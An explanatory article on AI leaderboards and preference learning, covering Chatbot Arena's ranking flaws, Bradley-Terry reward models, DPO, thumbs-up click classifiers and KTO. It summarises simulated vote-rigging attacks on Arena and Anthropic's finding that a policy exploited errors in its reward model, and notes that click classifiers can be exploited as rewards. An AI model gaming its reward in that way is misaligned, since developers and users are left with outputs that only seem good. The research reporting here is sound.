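This data could help companies prepare for the leaderboard because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice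 test of knowledge, fell slightly from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most, so the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts.

Arena objected that an AI model, rather than people, judged these comparisons. Singh and colleagues replied that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation covers models trained in many different ways, and it may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data helps, but it doesn't show how much this would raise a model's score on the public leaderboard.

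Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena retires models. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry fit can compare models that never met through shared opponents, but only if each model's strength stays the same. That strength can change when visitors' prompts change, and between April 2023 and January 2025 the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A multilingual model that Arena retired early would have had little chance to benefit from this shift.

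The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When the mix of tasks shifted towards the second after D had been retired, the fit ranked B and C too high and A and D too low. The simulation used deliberately large differences between tasks, so it shows that the error is possible but not how large it is on Arena.

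### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and to state that any company may test several variants before release. It also said that if a company tests more than 10 variants in parallel, it will label the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in, which directly reduces the error from picking a variant that scored well by luck.

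Later rules address the Maverick problem. Under the Arena policy of April 30, 2026, a company must confirm in writing that the model it tests is the one it intends to release. If the company releases a different model, or doesn't release the model within two weeks of the score, Arena removes the tested model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. The company must also give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days. Another version of the rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a public commitment to release the model, such as a blog post.

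Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant a company tests, and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants, for example three at a time. Arena included neither change in its reply, and said its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. Companies could therefore still test many variants and release the one that voters liked best.

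### How few votes can change the leader

Even when votes are honest and the set of models doesn't change, the order of the top models can be close to random. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could delete to change the leader in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Testing every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed. This method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order, so the true minimum may be lower.

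Deleting just two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Both of the deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results have the most influence on the fit, much as they do in Elo's update. If a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the loss counts against it 19 times as much as a win would have counted in its favour. One careless vote on a mismatched pair can therefore affect a score more than several votes between closely matched models.

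Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other leaderboards and on sports results.

| Contests | Deletions needed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

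MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was the most robust of these. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges explain this, but MT-bench also has only six models, so its leader may have had a bigger lead. Replacing the human judges with AI didn't reliably help. Compared with human judging, changing the leader took more deletions on Chatbot Arena (nine) but fewer on MT-bench (40).

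The two-vote result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the worst possible deletions, and losing two random votes would almost never matter. The result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo were practically tied, which their intervals also showed. Intervals don't remove the problem entirely, because the researchers also found cases where a model was the only one ranked first after allowing for uncertainty, then lost that status when they deleted a small share of the votes.

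Gaps on the November 2026 leaderboard are only slightly wider. Judging from the leader's interval in the mid-month table, deleting about 50 of the votes that helped it most would erase its 4-point lead.

Careless voting can also move models that are further apart. Huang and colleagues cite Zhao and others (2025), who replaced 10% of the votes with random ones and found that two models moved by up to five ranks. To make rankings steadier, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't separate good models from bad ones, and sending specialist questions to people who can judge the answers.

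### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who wants to raise a model's rank could cast dishonest votes. Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent this, but a determined voter may be able to work out which model wrote an answer. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated such attacks using about 1.7 million past votes across 129 models, rather than on the live site. They found that hundreds of dishonest votes could improve a model's rank. They also tested several defences and concluded that Chatbot Arena needed stronger ones.

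According to Huang and colleagues, a group that included members of Arena's own team also found that attackers could identify models accurately enough to target them. The group recommended requiring voters to log in, limiting how fast they can vote and looking for suspicious patterns. Singh and colleagues list some protections that Arena already had by 2025, including bot detection and a limit on votes from each internet address. They also warn that Arena tells companies the code names of their unreleased models, which could help a company's staff recognise and favour their own model.

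These studies measure what an attacker could do in simulations. They don't show that anyone has changed Arena's real rankings this way. But the top models are only a few points apart, so an attack could change their order by moving a score slightly, and a company could gain a lot of publicity from first place.

### Arena's paying customers

Arena began as a university project funded by grants and donations. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), its early supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Google's data science platform, Kaggle. When the team formed a company in April 2025, it promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider".

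That September the company began selling AI Evaluations, which LMArena says uses feedback from the site's visitors to show businesses, developers and AI labs how models perform in practice. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Arena was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times its rate in December. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring.

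Some labs that pay Arena for evaluations also compete on its public leaderboard. The market research firm Sacra argues in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that even the appearance of favouritism could damage Arena, because customers pay for its methods only if they trust them. Arena responds that its rankings reflect its community's preferences and that it applies the same testing rules to everyone.

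Payment could give a lab an advantage without changing how Arena calculates scores. A lab that buys detailed feedback learns more about what Arena's voters like and can tune its next model to suit them. Outsiders can check Arena's calculations because the company has published its ranking code, but the rest is harder to check. Singh and colleagues did not have the full voting records, and Arena had removed the private battles from the data it released.

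## How do comparisons become a reward for training?

To score individual answers instead of whole models, developers replace the list of strengths in the Bradley-Terry model with a reward model. This is a neural network that gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y).

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. In the standard design that Lambert describes, developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model this way. It had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy had 175 billion. They chose the smaller size because it saved computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

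### The loss for one comparison

The sigmoid of the gap between two scores again gives the chance that the labeller picks the first answer, and the aim, as in Arena's fit, is to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Multiplying thousands of probabilities gives a number too small to work with, so developers add their logarithms instead, and they reverse the sign because training software minimises. The loss for one comparison is

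loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

As the gap grows, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − sigmoid(gap), which is the probability the reward model assigned to the response the labeller rejected. Elo's update after a win contains the same term. It scales how strongly each comparison pushes the two scores apart, so the push weakens as the gap grows.

| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss | Push on the scores |
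|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Early in training, a reward model might score the two answers about water boiling on a mountain at 0.2 for A, which is short and correct, and 0.7 for B, which is long and has the Everest error. The labeller chose A, so the gap is A's score minus B's, or −0.5. This gives her choice a probability of 0.38, which makes the loss 0.97 and the push 0.62. If one training step moves each score by half the push, A rises to 0.51 and B falls to 0.39. The gap is then 0.12, the loss is 0.63, and the next push is 0.47.

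A real training step changes the network's weights, which are used to score every answer, so the scores of other answers move too. This is how a reward model learns to score answers that nobody has judged. It can also learn to reward brevity instead of accuracy, because A is both shorter and more accurate than B, and this one comparison fits either explanation.

The loss never quite reaches zero, so if a pair always gets the same label, training keeps pushing its two scores apart. Conflicting labels stop this. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer output A to output B, then at a gap of 1 the 73 pushes of 0.27 in one direction balance the 27 pushes of 0.73 in the other. Most pairs have only one label, so the opposing pushes have to come from similar pairs, and they don't restrain a network that memorises each pair separately. According to Lambert, developers usually go through the data only once to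 avoid this memorisation.

### Rankings of several answers

A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine answers gave between 6 and 36 comparisons each. These comparisons overlap heavily because each answer in a ranking of nine, for example, appears in eight pairs.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same answer could be used in up to eight separate updates. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and making one update from their average loss. Averaging also stops a nine-answer ranking from counting six times as much as a four-answer one. Grouping the pairs saves computation too, because the reward model processes each answer once instead of once per pair.

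In a test with five groups of labellers, reward models trained on four of the groups predicted 72.4% of those labellers' choices and 69.6% of the fifth group's. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so there was little room for higher accuracy.

### Converting reward gaps into Elo points

Because the loss and Elo's prediction use the same curve, a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, used this conversion to check reward models' predictions against people's choices.

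On comparisons held back from training, a reward model trained only on helpfulness data picked the labellers' choice about as often as the sigmoid of the gap between its two scores predicted. A reward model trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

The predictions were less accurate for policies trained to score highly. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training, and converted the same versions' reward scores into Elo points. The converted scores were well above the Elo ratings from the crowdworkers' choices, partly because the reward scores were for single replies added to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers had whole conversations with the models.

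The paper suggests two further causes. First, score gaps may not add up. If model X leads Y by 2 and Y leads Z by 2, the formula gives X a lead of 4 over Z, or a 98% win rate, but the real lead is probably smaller. Second, the reward model may overrate the kind of text the policy has learned to write. Anthropic tested this by splitting its comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. When it trained a policy against one reward model, the two models' scores agreed at first, but the second model's scores later fell below the first's. The policy was evidently exploiting errors specific to the reward model it was trained against. This test would miss errors that both reward models shared, so the real problem could be larger.

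Anthropic used the reward model's score directly as the reward, with a very small KL penalty. The paper says there is no good reason for this beyond simplicity and earlier practice. A score can predict choices accurately without being the best thing to maximise, and the paper suggests that penalising bad answers more heavily might work better.

### Scores for different prompts

Because the loss uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, it leaves part of the score undetermined. If f(x) is any function of the prompt, adding it to the reward gives

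[r(x, y_chosen) + f(x)] − [r(x, y_rejected) + f(x)] = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

The f(x) terms cancel, so the loss and the ranking of answers to each prompt stay the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that the zero point of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt.

Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 and 0.2 to the two answers about boiling water, and 5.1 and 4.6 to two poems about a goldfish. The weaker poem isn't necessarily better than the correct explanation, because another reward model could give the poems −2.9 and −3.4 and fit the same comparisons equally well. Arena can put all its models on one scale because they are compared directly or through shared opponents. Labellers don't normally compare a poem with an explanation of air pressure, so nothing connects the two scales. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by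 labellers averaged zero, but they used one shift for all prompts, which leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

The offset makes no difference when a reward model picks the best of several answers to one prompt. In principle, it doesn't affect reinforcement learning either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that two rewards differing only by f(x) have the same best policy under a KL penalty, since the policy chooses the answer but not the prompt. In practice, large differences in the offset between prompts can make training noisy. Some earlier projects reduced this noise by subtracting the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt.

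Comparing scores across different prompts causes problems. A developer who filters training data with a threshold of 2 would keep both poems and neither explanation. Average scores can be used to compare two policies on the same prompts, because the offsets cancel, but not on different prompts.

Combining several rewards can also cause trouble if the result depends on where zero is, because comparisons don't determine that. An example is the rule "ignore helpfulness if the safety score is below zero". A weighted sum avoids this problem when ranking answers to one prompt, since the offsets add the same amount to every answer's score.

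### How much the offset matters for filtering data

The offset may still contain information, even though comparisons don't fix it. A reward model might learn, without being trained to, that some prompts tend to get better answers than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how useful the offset is by pooling answers to many prompts, keeping the 30% with the highest reward scores, and measuring the average human rating of the answers they kept.

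The main pool had four answers to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The test kept 454 of these answers. A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83. The sets selected by six reward models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, while choosing the answers with the highest human ratings would give 3.73.

The researchers then removed most of the offset by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of twelve other answers that two small language models had written. This kept the order of answers within every prompt but made the selected sets worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the reward model with the largest drop, half of the selected answers changed, and the new ones had ratings averaging 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which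 the researchers used as judges, also selected worse sets after the subtraction.

So the raw offsets contained useful information about which prompts had better answers. About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's human ratings is between prompts, and the subtraction discarded much of what the reward models had learned about that variation.

The offsets were unreliable, though. On a later dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings barely differed between prompts on average, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores came from differences between prompts. A fixed threshold also transferred badly. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

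Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on the ratings themselves, which do contain information about each prompt's average score. They split the training loss into the error in that average and the error in the differences between its answers' scores. One version trained on both parts, a second used averages shuffled among the prompts, and a third left the averages out.

At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than the version without averages did, and 0.11 points higher than the shuffled version did. It was slightly worse at ranking answers to the same prompt, with 75.3% accuracy compared with 76.1% without averages. The usual benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer who used them to choose between these two versions would have picked the one without averages, which was worse for filtering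 data.

These gains are small on a scale from 0 to 4. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained models on data filtered with and without the subtraction and found no difference. The study is therefore a good reason for developers to test a reward model on the selection they plan to make, but it doesn't show that better selection produces a better policy.

### Training the policy without a separate reward model

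Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, makes use of the same cancellation. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, the reward minus a KL penalty, here with weight β. For a known reward, this goal has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model writes answer y, and π*(y|x) is the probability under the best policy. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy thus raises the probability of high-reward answers and lowers that of others, and a smaller β makes these changes larger. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to calculate exactly. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

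r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two answers. Putting this reward into the pairwise loss, with the policy being trained, π, in place of π*, gives DPO's loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − β log[π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)])

The policy's own probabilities now replace the reward model. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy has become 4 times as likely as the reference model to write answer A and half as likely to write B. The ratio of A's probability to B's has grown by a factor of 8, whose natural logarithm is about 2.1, so the reward gap is 0.21 and the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 55%. A gap of 1 would need a factor of about 22,000. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making each token in a 100-token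 answer A about 10% more likely is enough.

Each training step pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, A, and pushes down that of the rejected answer, B, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers removed this weighting, the policy could degenerate. But the loss depends only on the relative change, so A can become less likely as long as B falls further. Halving the probability of A and cutting that of B to an eighth of its value has the same effect on the loss as making A four times as likely and leaving B unchanged.

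*Direct Preference Optimization* tested the method on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue. On the summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO did better than the best result from PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT and Anthropic's early models. DPO is also simpler, because it needs no separate reward model and no new answers during training. But basic DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model can score new answers as the policy changes. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, so it makes the same assumptions about people's choices.

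### What the comparison model assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions. Preferences must be consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single score must capture everything that matters about an answer, and only the gap between two scores can affect the choice. Each comparison must be independent of the others, with no differences between labellers.

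A single careful labeller can break the first of these. Suppose three answers rank A > B > C on correctness, B > C > A on completeness, and C > A > B on tone. A labeller who picks whichever answer wins on two of the three will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every choice, although the labeller's choices are completely predictable.

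Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out exactly when the Bradley-Terry model fits. For any three answers A, B and C, the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C must equal the odds of A beating C. The earlier example in which A beat C in only 52 of 100 votes fails this test. When the data fail it, minimising the loss gives the closest fit, with more weight on pairs that appear more often, as on Arena. A developer can therefore change the scores by changing which pairs labellers see, even if nobody's preferences change.

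Pukdee and colleagues also show how to collect data that always fits. For each prompt, a developer can draw the winning answers from a "good" source, such as a strong language model, and the losing answers independently from a "bad" one, such as a weak model. The score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source is than the bad one to write the answer. But a score that fits perfectly can still be a poor measure of quality. If the strong model uses more bullet points, bullet points will tend to raise the score whether or not they help the reader.

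Comparison scores can also mislead developers who treat them as other kinds of probability. An outcome that is likely to win a comparison isn't necessarily likely to happen. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied language models that predict what will happen in a described situation. The Bradley-Terry solution put an average of 37.9 percentage points of probability on outcomes that never occurred in that situation.

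The assumption about noise is also doubtful. Labellers may be more consistent about two short sums than about two long legal arguments, even if the score gap is the same. One remedy is to assume that some choices are random, as Christiano and colleagues did. If a fifth of the choices are coin flips, a predicted win rate of 90% drops to 82%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to choices made by language models, and also found that several underlying orderings predicted those choices better than a single one. This matters because AI models now supply some of the judgements used in training. People differ too, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different groups among them.

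### Replacing the single score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each possible rating. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and gives the rejected answer 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability that the chosen answer gets the higher rating is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63, and training increases it. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which the spread of possible scores always has the same shape. When each rating has its own probability, an answer that divides labellers can have one peak at a low rating and another at a high one.

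Comparisons alone still don't determine what a rating of 3 means, so the researchers labelled some answers "good", "normal" or "bad" and trained the reward model to rate each one within the matching part of the scale. This addresses the prompt offset directly, because a good poem and a good explanation should both get high ratings.

Across four benchmarks, their 32-billion-parameter reward model averaged 73.9% with these labels and 74.2% without them. GPT-4o, by now an old model, averaged 71.3%. The labels may still be useful, because an absolute scale makes little difference when a benchmark compares answers to the same prompt. A test like Poolwise's would measure their value better.

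Other reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one. Developers often train them by rewarding the correct choice, but with only two options a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with human-written ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26% of its correct choices, and a smaller specialised model did so for 44%. Rewarding critiques that matched the main points of the human ones also made the choices more accurate.

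The percentages are rough because an AI model judged whether the critiques matched, and a critique can make a valid point that the human reviewer missed. The researchers checked this method against only 49 hand-labelled examples, and its best versions were right on about 92% of them.

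## How can thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks be used for training?

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer, so it doesn't supply the pair of answers that the Bradley-Terry loss needs. Developers can still monitor these clicks when they release a new model and withdraw it if thumbs-downs rise. They can also train the policy to imitate only the answers that users liked. Or they can train a classifier to predict users' clicks and use its predictions as a reward. They can also train the policy directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

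Reinforcement learning gives the policy more room to exploit flaws in the clicks than filtering does, because the policy can search for new text that scores even higher. A filter only picks among answers that a model has already written. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe training click classifiers for a social chat product at Meta. They judged these classifiers too easy to exploit as rewards in reinforcement learning, and used the thumbs-up one only to help rank candidate answers for filtering.

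### Predicting the click

A click classifier reads the conversation x and the answer y and produces a score u, which the sigmoid turns into the probability of a click. The label s is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −[s × log sigmoid(u) + (1 − s) × log(1 − sigmoid(u))]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given answer. If the classifier predicts a 20% chance of a click, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, when the user clicks, and −log 0.8, or 0.22, when the user doesn't. The push on the score is s − sigmoid(u), the actual result minus the expected one, as in Elo's update. Here, the score is pushed up by 0.8 when a user clicks and down by 0.2 when a user doesn't, so the pushes balance if one user in five clicks.

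Nie and colleagues used this loss for thumbs, heart emojis and written feedback, and to predict whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

Labels on single answers carry less information than comparisons between pairs, but the loss in accuracy can be small. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a public set of Anthropic's comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the other 1 if the labeller had chosen it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking labellers' preferred answers than a reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This test was easier than real use, because every answer had a label and a labeller had deliberately judged each one.

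### Correcting for rare clicks

Clicks are so rare that developers often add extra positive examples to the training data. Han and colleagues worked with heart reactions to Meta's AI assistant, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. In their training set of a million examples, 10% had hearts. A classifier trained on such data predicts far too many clicks, but a simple correction exists:

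real odds = predicted odds × (odds of a click in real data / odds of a click in training data)

The odds of a heart are 1 to 999 in real data and 1 to 9 in the training data, so the correction divides the predicted odds by 111. A prediction of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 111, or about 0.9%.

| Classifier's prediction | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
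| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 47% |

The correction assumes that the developers drew their clicked and unclicked examples at random from all the clicked and unclicked answers.

Dividing all the odds by the same number doesn't change the order of the answers, so measures that depend only on order don't need the correction. Han and colleagues report one such measure, an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer with a heart scores higher than a randomly chosen answer without one. Guessing would give 0.5.

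The correction can, however, change which model has the higher average. Suppose the classifier predicts 60% for every answer from model X, and for model Y it predicts 10% for half the answers and 90% for the rest. Before the correction, X has the higher average, 60% to 50%. After it, X averages 1.3% and Y averages 3.8%, so users would click on Y's answers almost three times as often.

The correction also weakens the effect of clicks in mixed rewards. If a reward includes 0.3 times the click probability, a rise from 10% to 50% adds 0.12 before the correction and only 0.0024 after it. A bigger weight can't fully make up for this, because the correction shrinks some increases more than others. A rise from 50% to 90% also adds 0.12 before the correction, but 0.02 after it. Developers could use the log-odds as the reward instead, since the correction then just subtracts 4.7 from every score. But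 that changes the goal, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as a rise from 0.9% to 7.5%.

Han and colleagues report an average prediction of 0.022 for their baseline model, about 22 times the real rate of hearts. But across ten versions of Meta's model, the average prediction on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests, so a developer could use it to spot a version that users would like less before releasing it. Ten versions is a small sample. The researchers also recommend separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because hearts mostly reflect a positive tone.

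### Most answers get no click

People rarely click thumbs, even on a tool they use for work. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked a thumb on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in 2% of conversations.

Han and colleagues labelled every answer without a heart as 0. That makes sense for predicting hearts, but a 0 doesn't mean the answer was bad. If 600 of 1,000 answers satisfied their users and one of those got a heart, 599 of the 999 answers labelled 0 were satisfactory. The classifier has to learn what makes people click, which includes topic, mood and timing as well as quality. Their classifier penalised justified refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

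Nie and colleagues found several such patterns in their own data. Users tended to click on a final answer rather than on the clarifying question before it, so the classifier learned to score long answers above questions. Users also often clicked at the end of a conversation, where compliments and goodbyes are common. The share of positive clicks varied by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could score well by recognising the activity. Click data determine the average score for each prompt, which comparisons leave arbitrary, but that average partly reflects how willing people are to click on that kind of conversation.

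A developer could drop the unclicked answers and train only on thumbs-up against thumbs-down. This avoids wrongly scoring unclicked answers as zero, but the people who click are not typical users. According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), satisfied and dissatisfied users click feedback buttons more often than neutral users do. Asking everyone for feedback brings in some neutral users but annoys some people, which creates another bias.

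The effect can be large. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive, although they estimate that 83% of the answers were satisfactory. That estimate comes from their own earlier filing, but the arithmetic is plausible. If 830 of 1,000 answers are good, and users click on 1% of the good answers and 9.5% of the bad ones, they give about 8 thumbs-ups and 16 thumbs-downs, so only about 34% of the clicks are positive.

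The same 24 clicks would also fit a system with only 340 good answers, if users clicked on 2.4% of all answers regardless of quality. No formula can distinguish these two cases using the clicks alone. Morandi and Viswanathan tested ways of estimating quality with simulated clicks on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The share of positive clicks differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical model was off by 4 to 13 points when they supplied rough information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click, and by 22 to 33 points without it.

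They argue that operators can get this information from the feedback. That seems doubtful, because a high ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up could mean either that the answers are poor or that unhappy users click more often. It would be safer to have labellers rate a random sample of all answers, including those that received no clicks.

### Training directly on thumbs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a way to train the policy on thumbs without a classifier. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as the money they already have. Each extra dollar matters less the further it is from that point, and losses weigh more than gains. In a gambling experiment Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the typical person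 gave a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain.

In KTO, the quantity that rises or falls is the log-ratio from DPO, r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). DPO compares it with the log-ratio of the rejected answer. A thumbs-up comes with no rejected answer, so KTO subtracts a reference point z₀ instead. This is the average log-ratio over the answers that the policy itself would write, which is the KL divergence from the reference model. The sigmoid then turns the difference into a value between 0 and 1, and the loss is the shortfall from the maximum:

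thumbs-up: loss = λ_D × [1 − sigmoid(β(r − z₀))]

thumbs-down: loss = λ_U × [1 − sigmoid(β(z₀ − r))]

λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers, and β sets how quickly the value levels off.

Suppose the policy is about 12 times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, which gives a log-ratio of 2.5. If the reference point z₀ is 0.5, the answer is 2 above it. With β = 0.5, the sigmoid's input is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and its output is 0.73. With both weights at 1, the loss is 0.27 if the user clicked thumbs-up and 0.73 if the user clicked thumbs-down, in which case training lowers the answer's probability.

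The reference point, z₀, discourages crude changes. If the policy makes a liked answer more likely by adding emojis to everything it writes, the average log-ratio rises too, and the answer gains little over z₀. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow because it would mean generating many new answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a training batch with an answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios and replace a negative average with zero, which they acknowledge gives a biased estimate. Leaving out the reference point lowered scores by about 4 points on two tests of reasoning and mathematics.

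KTO also responds weakly to very surprising labels, whereas DPO tends to respond more strongly to them. If a user clicks thumbs-down on an answer whose log-ratio is 12 above the reference point instead of 2, KTO pushes the log-ratio down only about an eightieth as strongly, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. This helps when the click was a mistake, but it can also keep the policy from learning from the correct labels it most needs.

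The weights compensate for uneven numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, each undesirable answer could have a weight (λ_U) of 1 and each desirable answer a weight (λ_D) between 10 and 15. Where avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic text, they suggest giving the undesirable answers more weight instead. The weights don't correct for missing feedback, because they depend only on the answers that users clicked.

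### How KTO compares with other methods

In the 2024 experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on what are now older models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable answer, then asked GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with the dataset's reference answers. The results were close when both methods started from a model already trained to imitate good answers. Without that earlier training, KTO did better on the larger Llama models, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

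The researchers also checked whether KTO still benefited from training on paired answers. When they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, a KTO-trained model won 63% of its comparisons, against 60% for a DPO-trained model with all the data. This shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better, because each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points. The labels also came from existing comparison data, so the experiments did not test real clicks, where some answers get no click and the people who click are not typical users. The researchers recommend KTO for yes-or-no labels and expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent comparisons.

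*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) compares KTO with binary classifier optimisation, a later method that uses the same labels. This method treats the policy's log-ratio as the score of a click classifier and trains the policy with cross-entropy. Its loss is an upper bound on DPO's, so lowering it keeps DPO's loss low without any paired answers. Unlike KTO, it still makes large updates on answers whose scores strongly disagree with their labels, which should help if the labels are reliable but hurt if they are careless.

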